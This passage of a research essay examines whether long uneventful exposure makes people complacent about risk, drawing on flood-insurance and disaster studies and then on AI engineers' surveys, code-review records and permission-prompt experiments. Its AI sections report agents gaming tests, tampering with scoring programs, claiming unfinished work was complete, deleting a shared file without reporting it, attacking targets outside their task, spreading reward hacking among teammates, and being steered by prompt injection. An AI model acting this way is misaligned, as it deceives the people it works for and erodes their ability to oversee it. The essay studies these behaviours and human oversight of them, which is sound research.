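Koudijs and Voth could not determine why the groups diverged. The near loss may simply have been vivid, exposed lenders may have learned that they were poor at choosing borrowers, or unexposed lenders may have credited their escape to their own skill. The last explanation is close to the familiarity claim, since these lenders would have treated a lucky run of safe loans as evidence that their lending was safe.

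### How quickly caution fades

In the Amsterdam figures, the gap between the two groups appears to have largely closed within two years, but there were too few loans to measure the speed reliably. Flood insurance in the United States provides far more data. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy it. The federal government sets the price, and a past flood in the home does not raise it. A change in purchases after a flood is therefore a reasonable sign that homeowners have changed their minds about the risk.

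Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that flood insurance purchases jumped after a flood and then steadily declined to their old level. He mainly compared flooded communities with others in the same state and year, from 1990 to 2007. The number of policies per person showed no trend before a flood. It was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after nine years.

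Homeowners did not seem to use floods to learn how much damage to expect, since purchases rose by similar amounts after floods that did little damage and floods that did a lot. Purchases also rose by about 3% in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. This rise was no larger when the flood struck the county whose flood history most resembled their own, although it should have been if viewers were carefully working out what the news meant for them.

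Company managers respond similarly to near misses. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied American firms near, but not in, an area hit by a hurricane. These firms increased their cash reserves by 1.1% of total assets, or about $15 million on average, compared with firms further away. Their reserves returned to normal within two years. The firms had no reason for the increase, because the hurricane had not made another one more likely.

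Dessaint and Matray point out that slow learning can't easily explain such a quick reversal. If a manager estimates the risk from 50 years of records, one more quiet year should lower that estimate by only about 2%.

Firms increased their cash holdings the first and second times a hurricane narrowly missed them, but not after that. This looks like habituation in the safety researchers' broad sense, but the managers with the most near misses behaved most sensibly, perhaps because they had learned that a nearby hurricane was not new information about their risk.

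Professional lenders still react to disasters near their borrowers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk?* that banks charged firms near a disaster area an interest margin about 6% (0.13 percentage points) higher than they charged more distant firms. The effect faded within a year. It was weaker when more banks shared the loan, which suggests that group decisions may dampen the reaction.

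### Forgetting as a model of learning

Gallagher tested whether homeowners could be learning from floods by Bayes' rule. In his basic model, homeowners who have seen S floods in t years estimate the yearly chance of a flood as (S + α)/(t + α + β). Here α and β describe their initial belief, as if they had already seen α floods in α + β years. With α = β = 1 and no floods, the estimate is 1/(t + 2), the same as for a worker with a uniform prior and a clean record.

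In a second model, homeowners gradually forget. Each year that passes multiplies the weight of an old observation by δ, a number below 1. If δ is 0.8, a flood five years ago counts about a third as much as one this year, and a flood 20 years ago counts about 1% as much. The weights of all past years add up to at most 1/(1 − δ), which is five when δ is 0.8, so someone who has lived by the river for decades has the equivalent of only five years' evidence.

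Suppose two towns have each flooded once every ten years for 50 years, most recently ten years ago. This year one floods and the other stays dry, and then both have nine quiet years. Homeowners in both towns started with α = 1 and β = 9, an initial estimate of 10%.

| Estimated yearly chance of a flood | Flooded town, this year | Dry town, this year | Flooded town, nine years later | Dry town, nine years later |
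|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners remember everything | 11.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Homeowners forget (δ = 0.8) | 14.1% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 6.8% |

With perfect memory, the estimate in the flooded town is 17% higher than in the dry one both this year and nine years later. With forgetting, it is 89% higher this year but only 13% higher nine years later. The insurance data look more like the second case. When Gallagher fitted both models, the perfect-memory model generally predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline. Among the models that fitted acceptably, the best always gave less weight to older floods.

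However, a community's awareness of a flood can fade even if no individual forgets it. Newcomers may know nothing about floods that happened before they arrived, and about 5.5% of people in an average county had moved there within the year. A model with this turnover fitted the data acceptably for many choices of initial belief, even when residents remembered every flood they had lived through.

Gallagher's direct evidence on turnover is mixed. Insurance purchases fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but counties with many newcomers did not differ clearly from those with few. He had only community totals, so he could not tell whether the people who dropped their insurance were those who had bought it after the flood. The same uncertainty would arise if a factory's workforce became careless ten years after an explosion, because the workers who remembered it might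 be as careful as ever, but most of them might have left.

The forgetting model combines learning with bias. Forgetful homeowners revise their estimates in the right direction after every flood and every quiet year, but they give recent years too much weight if the risk is constant. If the true chance in the example is 10% a year, people in the flooded town overestimate it for about four years and then underestimate it until the next flood. Because most years are quiet, a forgetful person would underestimate a rare hazard most of the time.

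This is an error only if old observations are still relevant. Gallagher assumed that each community's flood risk stayed the same from 1958 to 2007, and when he tested whether one year's flooding affected the next, he found no sign that it did. Under those conditions, a flood in 1960 is as informative as one in 2000. But after a change like the new timetable at Roade, old evidence should be given less weight.

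People may also learn well when the evidence is recent. Gallagher contrasts his result with a study of a cancer cluster, in which a model that assumed perfect memory fitted people's responses. All the cancer cases occurred within three years, whereas the floods were spread over decades. Practitioners might therefore learn accurately about frequent injuries while forgetting a catastrophe that happened 20 years ago.

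### Executives who grew up with disasters

A disaster can also affect people for decades. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn’t kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, studied 1,508 American-born chief executives who ran listed companies between 1992 and 2012. For each executive, they measured deaths from floods, storms, earthquakes and other disasters, relative to population, in the executive's county of birth when he or she was aged 5 to 15. The 10% of executives whose counties had the highest death rates formed the severe group. About 30% had no such deaths in their county, and the remaining 60% formed the mild group.

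The analysis compared executives with different childhood exposure to disasters, adjusting for firm, year, and the executive's state and year of birth. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group and executives whose counties had no disaster deaths.

| Measure | Mild exposure | Severe exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of assets | +3.3 | −3.5 |
| Cash as a share of assets | −1.2 | +2.2 |
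| Chance of trying to buy another listed company in a given year | +6.1 | −8.1 |
| Yearly volatility of the share price | +3.7 | −3.6 |

Executives with mild exposure to disasters took more risks than those with no exposure, while those with severe exposure took fewer. Bernile and colleagues suggest that people who live through disasters without extreme consequences become less sensitive to the downside of risk. If that is right, the executives had not simply learned to judge their business risks accurately, since a flood in 1955 is no guide to how much a company should borrow in 2005. Some of the extra risks also seem to have been poor ones. When executives in the mild group announced a takeover, their company's shares did about 0.6% worse than those of companies whose executives had no disaster exposure.

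The result for mild exposure matters most for the familiarity claim, but it is the less secure of the two. In a county of a million people, one storm death would put a child in the mild group, even if the victim was a stranger on the far side of the county. In a county of 5,000, one death would produce a rate 200 times as high. Small counties therefore tend to have either no deaths or a high death rate, while large ones often fall in between. The standard controls include a county's long-run rate of disaster deaths but not its population, so the mild group may have taken more risks partly because more of them grew up in cities.

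Another test compared executives who grew up in counties hit by a major disaster with executives who grew up within 100 miles of one but escaped it. The first group ran their firms more cautiously. This supports the finding for severe exposure but does not test it for mild exposure.

Bernile and colleagues had to infer where the executives grew up from where they were born. They found stronger effects among the roughly three-quarters who apparently still lived in their birth state as teenagers, and no consistent effect when they assigned birth counties at random. Mistakes about where the executives grew up are therefore unlikely to have created the pattern.

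The Amsterdam lenders also escaped unharmed, but they became more cautious. They may have felt how close they came to losing their money, whereas a child who hears about a distant flood may mostly notice that everyone at home is fine. Near-miss experiments found a similar difference.

### From precautions to beliefs

None of the three main studies asked people how dangerous they thought anything was. They measured haircuts, insurance and company debt, which are precautions or risks that people take and can change while beliefs stay the same. For example, insurance companies earn money on each flood policy, so they might advertise more after a flood and persuade homeowners who were already worried to buy one. An executive who borrows heavily may see the danger clearly but mind it less.

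Dessaint and Matray came closer to measuring beliefs by reading firms' regulatory filings. After a hurricane passed nearby, firms were 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk, and the increase also disappeared within two years. Managers choose their words for investors and lawyers, but the pattern is at least a sign that concern about the hazard rose and fell along with cash holdings.

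It is also uncertain how far the results apply to dangerous work. Lenders and executives deal with risk in their jobs, but the risks in these studies were financial, and a miner who misjudges the roof may die. Flooded homeowners face physical danger, but they don't work with floods. They may go years without thinking about the river, whereas a miner has to look at the roof on every shift.

The studies are also better evidence of why caution rises than of why it fades. Chance largely decided who experienced a disaster, but everyone lived through the quiet years afterward. Caution may have faded because people kept encountering the hazard without harm, as the familiarity claim says, or only because time passed. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare flooded families who stayed by the river with those who had to move to higher ground. If both groups lost their fear of floods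 equally fast, living safely by the river would not explain the loss.

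## What the mechanism predicts for AI engineers, and surveys of what they believe

AI engineers here include the laboratory staff who build AI systems and the programmers who give those systems work every day. An engineer who works with AI agents can expect something to go wrong most weeks, whereas a householder may wait decades for a flood. AI engineers therefore get plenty of feedback about small failures, but none about the catastrophes that some of them fear, so long safe use should affect their perception of the two risks differently.

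### Small failures

Agents sometimes cheat by taking a shortcut that makes a task look finished, such as tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of test runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows three of these rates, plus one for Gemini 3.8 Flash that Faisal reports. The last two columns are calculated as if a model's chance of cheating were the same on every task and independent of what it did on the others.

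| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one cheat in 20 tasks | Clean tasks needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% | 373 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 98% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Practically certain | 4 |

Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure cheating, so the rates in ordinary work may be lower. But at a rate near 8%, an engineer who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would soon learn roughly how unreliable it is. Engineers' estimates of everyday failure should therefore end up close to the true rate, rising among those who trusted the agent too much at first. This prediction would be wrong if heavy users guessed failure rates less accurately than light users, and guessed too low.

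The less often a model cheats, the harder it is for engineers to learn its cheating rate from experience. If a model cheats on 0.8% of tasks, an engineer has an even chance of completing 86 tasks without seeing it cheat. An engineer who sees no cheating is in the same position as the laboratory participants who sampled a gamble a few times and never saw the rare loss.

She also has to notice the failures. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is a heavy user's account of two of Anthropic's Claude models. They often left out the harder parts of large tasks but claimed to have finished. On very difficult tasks, they quite commonly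 cheated without making that clear. The writer saw this mostly where results were hard to check, and expected much less of it in ordinary programming under close supervision.

The mechanism therefore predicts that engineers will judge an agent's reliability more accurately on code that passes or fails a test than on research summaries that are hard to check. If an agent cheats on 8% of summaries and an engineer catches one cheat in ten, she would put the rate at 0.8%, judging from experience.

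### A catastrophe with no record

Most of the AI failures that users report do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the true share of severe failures is probably smaller because people seldom post about trivial ones. No AI disaster has killed a large part of humanity, so engineers can't learn from experience how often to expect one.

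A year without such a disaster is very weak evidence that AI will never cause one. An engineer might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause a disaster and that, if it will, there was a 1 in 100 chance of it happening in the past year. After a year without one, Bayes' rule lowers her 5% only to 4.95%. A florist who has never used AI should make the same adjustment, because he also knows that no disaster happened. The engineer's thousands of safe tasks add almost nothing to what everyone already knows.

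An AI engineer's work may still give her indirect evidence about the risk of disaster. She might see an agent cheat in small ways, treat this as a warning sign like the space shuttle's eroded O-rings, and raise her estimate of the risk. Or she might watch an agent fail at simple jobs and conclude that this year's models are too weak to do great harm. Either conclusion could be reasonable, but in both cases she would be learning from what the agent did rather than from the absence of disaster.

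Worry and precautions may fall even if engineers' estimates of the risk do not. People on the virtual plank grew less anxious with each ride, and students in the gambling experiments took risks that were unwise by their own estimates. If engineers respond similarly, one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% this year will still say 5% next year, but will feel less troubled by it and check the agent's work less often. To refute this, researchers would have to follow the same engineers through many uneventful months and find that worry and checking had not declined. A steep fall in the estimate itself, with no new evidence except safe days, would point to bias.

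### When the model changes

An AI engineer may get a new model every few months, whereas the rock a miner works with changes little from year to year. In simulated cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models had, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate of any model Gray Swan has tested. The two tests measure different things, but an engineer could hardly have predicted either result from months of work with an older model. The cheating rates of Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which are from the same developer and generation, differ by a factor of more than two.

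Using the same model in a new way can also change the hazard. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

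An engineer who has supervised single agents for a year knows little about how a team of agents will behave. Failures in a team also come in clusters, so a long period without failures is weaker evidence that the team is safe.

If engineers' experience transfers only partly to a new model or set-up, their estimates should be less accurate in the first week than after several months of use. Sensible engineers would check more after each change, while complacent ones would stay as confident as before, as Summer Yue did when she moved her agent from a test inbox to her real one.

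### Developers' trust in AI output

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that surveys programmers each year, has the longest run of data on how practitioners see the everyday unreliability of AI tools. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

Developers' trust in AI tools fell as use grew. The share who trusted the accuracy of AI output dropped from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). If contact alone made people feel safe, trust should have risen. The fall is what one would expect if developers were learning from frequent, visible mistakes. In Stack Overflow's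 survey (2025), 66% complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite".

In the same survey, 47% of developers with more than ten years' experience distrusted AI output, compared with 43% of those with one to five years. Experience here means years of work rather than years of using AI. The more experienced developers may be better at spotting mistakes, or less keen on new tools.

The latest survey seems at first to show a dramatic reversal. Stack Overflow (2026) announced that over 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% the year before. But it had changed the question. In 2025 developers could choose only how far they trusted or distrusted the output's accuracy, while in 2026 they could say when they trusted it:

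| Answer in 2026 (14,304 respondents) | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% adds up every answer that includes the word "trust" without a "not" before it. A developer who relies on AI only when she can check the result might have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and been counted as trusting in 2026 without changing her mind. Her answer is also sensible, since she can tell how reliable an agent is only where she can see its mistakes.

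Attitudes are easier to compare across years because the question changed less. More than 70% of developers viewed AI tools favourably in 2023 and 2024, compared with 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users were positive. Familiarity could explain why daily users like the tools more, but it could also be that people who like the tools use them more often.

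Developers were also still cautious where mistakes could do the most harm. They mainly used AI to write code in areas they knew well (67%) and to find bugs (61%), and only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. The questions about these uses were different in the 2025 survey, so it is unclear whether this caution is fading.

These surveys can't show whether developers' estimates are accurate. Our World in Data notes that respondents aren't a random sample because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Both the mix of respondents and the models changed from year to year, and about a fifth of respondents in 2025 did not use AI at all. No one asked how often the tools failed. A better test would be to have engineers guess how many of an agent's next 100 tasks will contain a serious mistake, then count how many do.

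### Researchers' views of the larger risks

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had written papers on AI. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey. The two groups differed mainly in how they judged the benefits, although the gap resembles the familiarity effect. Fewer than 1% of the researchers agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When asked about harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

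When the researchers named their biggest worry about AI, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, meaning the extinction or permanent ruin of humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as correcting public debate. The figure is weaker evidence of how much risk researchers perceive, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction might still worry more about a harm she considers certain, such as lost jobs. The researchers also answered in the summer of 2024, before most engineers had worked with AI agents, and fewer than one in twelve of the people invited took part.

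O'Donovan and colleagues cite a competing prediction from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. The shuttle's engineers fit this prediction well, because they gave higher estimates of the risk than its managers did. O'Donovan's team also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues that fits it well, in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

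AI experts gave a higher chance of a major AI accident than the public did, the opposite of what the simple familiarity claim predicts. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median answer was 62% among AI experts and 35% among the public. People with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, who don't necessarily work with AI, said 70%. The gap between experts and the public may therefore reflect how much people had thought about the question rather than how often they had used AI.

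The best-known estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace. The median estimate was 5% and the average was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. The median was also 5% in 2022, before ChatGPT led many researchers to talk with an AI model every day. We would expect a stable estimate if people learned almost nothing about catastrophe from safe use. However, different people answered in the two years, so some researchers could have become calmer while others became more alarmed.

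The Forecasting Research Institute does survey the same panel of experts repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the panel began in June 2025 and completed three waves of questions in its first months. The institute asked the catastrophe questions in the ninth wave, and its account of that wave gives no earlier answers for comparison. If the institute repeats those questions and records how much each expert uses AI, it could show whether experts' estimates fall as they use AI more.

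### Knowing the arguments and using the models

An AI engineer may work with models daily for years without ever reading a paper on their dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured how much 111 experts, about 10% of those he invited, knew about safety ideas. They rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does scientific research better than the best humans.

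| Statement | Industry staff | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |

Industry staff were much more likely than safety researchers to call catastrophic risks overstated. But they did not differ consistently from academics, who presumably have less contact with commercial systems. Industry staff were slightly more dismissive than academics on the first and last statements and slightly less so on the other two.

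The groups were also very small. An average of 1.57 is possible with seven people giving whole-number answers but not with eight, nine or ten, and the industry averages are consistent with a group of 14. Differences of 0.3 between groups of this size could easily be chance. The two-point gap between industry staff and safety researchers is too large to be chance, but most of the safety researchers came through a single AI safety fellowship, and people who think the risk is overstated are unlikely to apply for one.

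The least concerned experts knew the least about safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue similar sub-goals, like self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The most concerned experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning and were less likely to work as engineers.

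So knowing the arguments may raise perceived risk, while contact with the models may lower it. Someone who reads about safety learns how AI could cause a catastrophe that everyday use gave no warning of, while someone who spends the day correcting an agent's mistakes may come to see it as a clumsy tool. A survey that asked only how familiar people were with AI would mix these effects and might find no link with perceived risk. But Field's results can't show that either kind of familiarity caused the difference, because people who think a danger is far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

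A small study at Harvard casts some doubt on the idea that people who know the arguments give higher estimates of the risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned 89 people before and after a talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. Before the talk, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disaster was 50.5%. People who already knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who didn't.

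After the talk, the average estimate rose to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. The experts had little to learn from the talk, like chemical workers who read a warning label that tells them nothing new, so ignoring a familiar argument need not mean they were habituated.

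The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, and was ten times as worried as the median researcher in 2023. People who know the arguments and reject them mostly did not attend, which could hide a link like the one Field found. The study also did not record which attendees worked with AI or how much they used it, so it tests the effect of arguments but not the effect of contact with AI.

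### Whether the industry is normalising unreliable output

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were repeating the mistake Vaughan had described at NASA. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the main steps of the argument. A model does not reliably follow its instructions, especially when an attacker hides other instructions in a web page or email that it reads (prompt injection). Companies nevertheless let the model's output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". They come to treat the lack of successful attacks as proof of security.

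Simon Willison, a programmer who had long worried about prompt injection, asked whether anyone would care about it until it caused economic harm large enough to make headlines. His question fits the pattern in flood insurance, where purchases jump after a flood.

Rehberger's argument is strongest where there is an attacker. An agent that has read 1,000 harmless emails may never have had its resistance to malicious ones tested. Attackers can also wait until agents control something worth stealing.

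He gives less reason to think that engineers perceive little risk. Only 6.6% of developers in the 2026 survey trusted AI with important decisions, and most of the rest trusted it only with checking or when the stakes were low. This is consistent with his argument, which, like Vaughan's, is about what organisations come to allow. An engineer could distrust every answer and still work for a firm that lets agents send emails unchecked.

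One reply to Rehberger is that practitioners have better evidence than their critics. AI lab staff see test results and unreleased models that outsiders don't, so if they are calm, they may have good reason. This argument is persuasive for failures that are common and easy to detect, but less so for those that are easy to miss. The Redwood Research post reports that many people, especially employees of AI companies, think current models are well aligned, meaning that the models really try to do what they should. Its author disagreed because he had seen so much overselling and cheating, and suggested that Anthropic's staff might be relying too heavily on their own metrics and ways of using the models. Both sides worked with AI daily, but they may have given it different kinds of work.

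Defenders of the industry can also point out that many of the most prominent warnings come from inside the laboratories. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement, which Kestin and Soares quote, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Knowing the technology well had evidently not led them to think it harmless. But the statements of a few executives don't show what a typical engineer believes, and they may serve other purposes.

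A sincere warning doesn't show that someone takes precautions. An engineer who fears that AI could cause human extinction may still approve an agent's next command without reading it, just as a roofer who knows the danger of falling may leave his harness in the van. To find out whether engineers take precautions, researchers have to look at what they review and approve as well as what they say.

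## Records and experiments on engineers who supervise AI agents

Engineers who supervise AI agents mainly review code that the agents have written and answer permission prompts, in which an agent asks for approval before taking an action such as running a command. Companies and websites keep records of both, so researchers can check whether engineers become less careful with experience without having to ask them, though the records are less helpful for explaining why.

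### Code reviewers who approved more and commented less

GitHub is a website where programmers work on shared code. Someone who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. These people wrote 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

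| Measure | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The change is smaller when each person's reviews are split into halves, with approval rising from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second, but it is still too large to be chance. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

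Yu and colleagues compared people's reviews with their own earlier reviews, so strict reviewers quitting can't explain the rise, as it could in a survey that compares veterans with recruits. Reviewers also had not become more lenient about all code. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by humans fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' code went from about seven points below the human rate to about ten points above it. However, this comparison is by calendar month, and too few reviewers had enough data to show how each person's treatment of the two kinds of code changed.

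The paper gives three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserved more trust. They may have had too much to review and approved code to get through the backlog. Or they may have habituated, and inspected each new pull request less closely because the earlier ones had turned out fine.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation because comments fell as approvals rose, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely. But the number of comments also depends on how many faults the code has. If the code got better, an equally careful reviewer would approve more of it and comment less. A reviewer with good reason to trust the code might also sensibly spend less time on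 it.

The evidence for overload is mixed. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. But reviewers were not clearly more likely to approve code that had waited longer.

Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers became careless. If 30 of every 100 pull requests deserved approval both at the start and at the end, a reviewer who approves 42 at the end is wrongly approving at least 12. But if the number that deserve approval has risen from 30 to 45, she is still rejecting at least 3 good ones.

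All the main agents in the data received updates during 2025, so their code may well have improved. But when Yu and colleagues estimated the effects of experience and date separately for each reviewer, approval rose more consistently with experience. These estimates are shaky because experience and date rise together and half of the reviewers had written no more than about 17 reviews. Experience could also improve the code itself, since someone who has worked with an agent for months may have learned which jobs it does well and stopped giving it the others.

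### Planted commands

Researchers can make up for the missing measure of quality by planting a mistake, because they then know what a careful person should have done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

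Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Habituation predicts a decline with repetition, but that decline accounts for few of the misses. If the early rate of 17% had held throughout, about 179 testers would have caught the command instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved it. Some testers may have already had the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work with agents, and others may never have read permission prompts carefully.

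The decline may also be partly due to differences between the testers who saw the command early and those who saw it late. Each tester saw only one, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who click without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been more common among those who reached 50 prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. An engineer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic was also explaining why its coding agent, Claude Code, would by default stop asking users to approve each action, so it had a reason to publish results that made human approval look weak. A rate of 13.6% is still not good for a clearly dangerous command, but the rate in real work could be quite different.

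Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and considers this a sign that many of them click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because careful users could also approve nearly every prompt. If 2 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a person who reads them all and refuses only those two will approve 99.8%. The planted command is much better evidence, because the right response was to refuse it.

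The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a large piece of work, so they don't accept everything the agent proposes. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and differ each time, which should slow habituation. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan, since they may want something different even when the plan is safe.

People outside the software industry did better in a simpler test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Most of them allowed the assistant to call an airport to confirm a flight, which was fairly harmless. They approved the other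 six, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet, 32% of the time.

Yan's participants refused about two-thirds of the more intrusive actions, while Anthropic's paid testers refused about one dangerous command in seven. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain English and made only 18 decisions, more than a third of which involved an action worth refusing. They also had no other work to do, whereas Anthropic's testers had to code at the same time, much like the people in the flight simulator who missed faults while steering.

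*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 cases, including some of the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. Even a careful reader would sometimes approve such a prompt. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever code is inside the script.

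Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. That figure would include a developer who often approves requests to read files without a close look but studies every deletion. More surprisingly, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents and also have more prompts to answer.

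### Experienced users who interrupt more

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's records of Claude Code, that new users let the agent run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions behind them. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. This suggests that experience doesn't simply make people complacent, since complacent users would intervene less.

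Anthropic interprets the two trends as "a shift in users' oversight strategy", according to company text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A beginner who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because she can say no at the next prompt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

This interpretation is reasonable, and it is the best evidence against simple complacency, but it doesn't show that the experienced users were safer. The most common reason they gave for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Both reasons are about getting the work done properly. An engineer may watch closely for wasted time and still miss a command that leaks a password, particularly if the command runs in a second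 and the agent carries on as normal.

The interruption rate per turn could also rise while people interrupt less often per action. Suppose a beginner's turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains ten. A beginner who interrupts 5% of turns then interrupts once per 100 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns does so 0.9 times per 100 actions.

Some of the rise from 20% to 40% in sessions run on full automatic approval may also come from selection, because people who dislike handing work to an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. New users already ran a fifth of their sessions this way, so many people were giving up individual checks before long experience with this agent could have reassured them.

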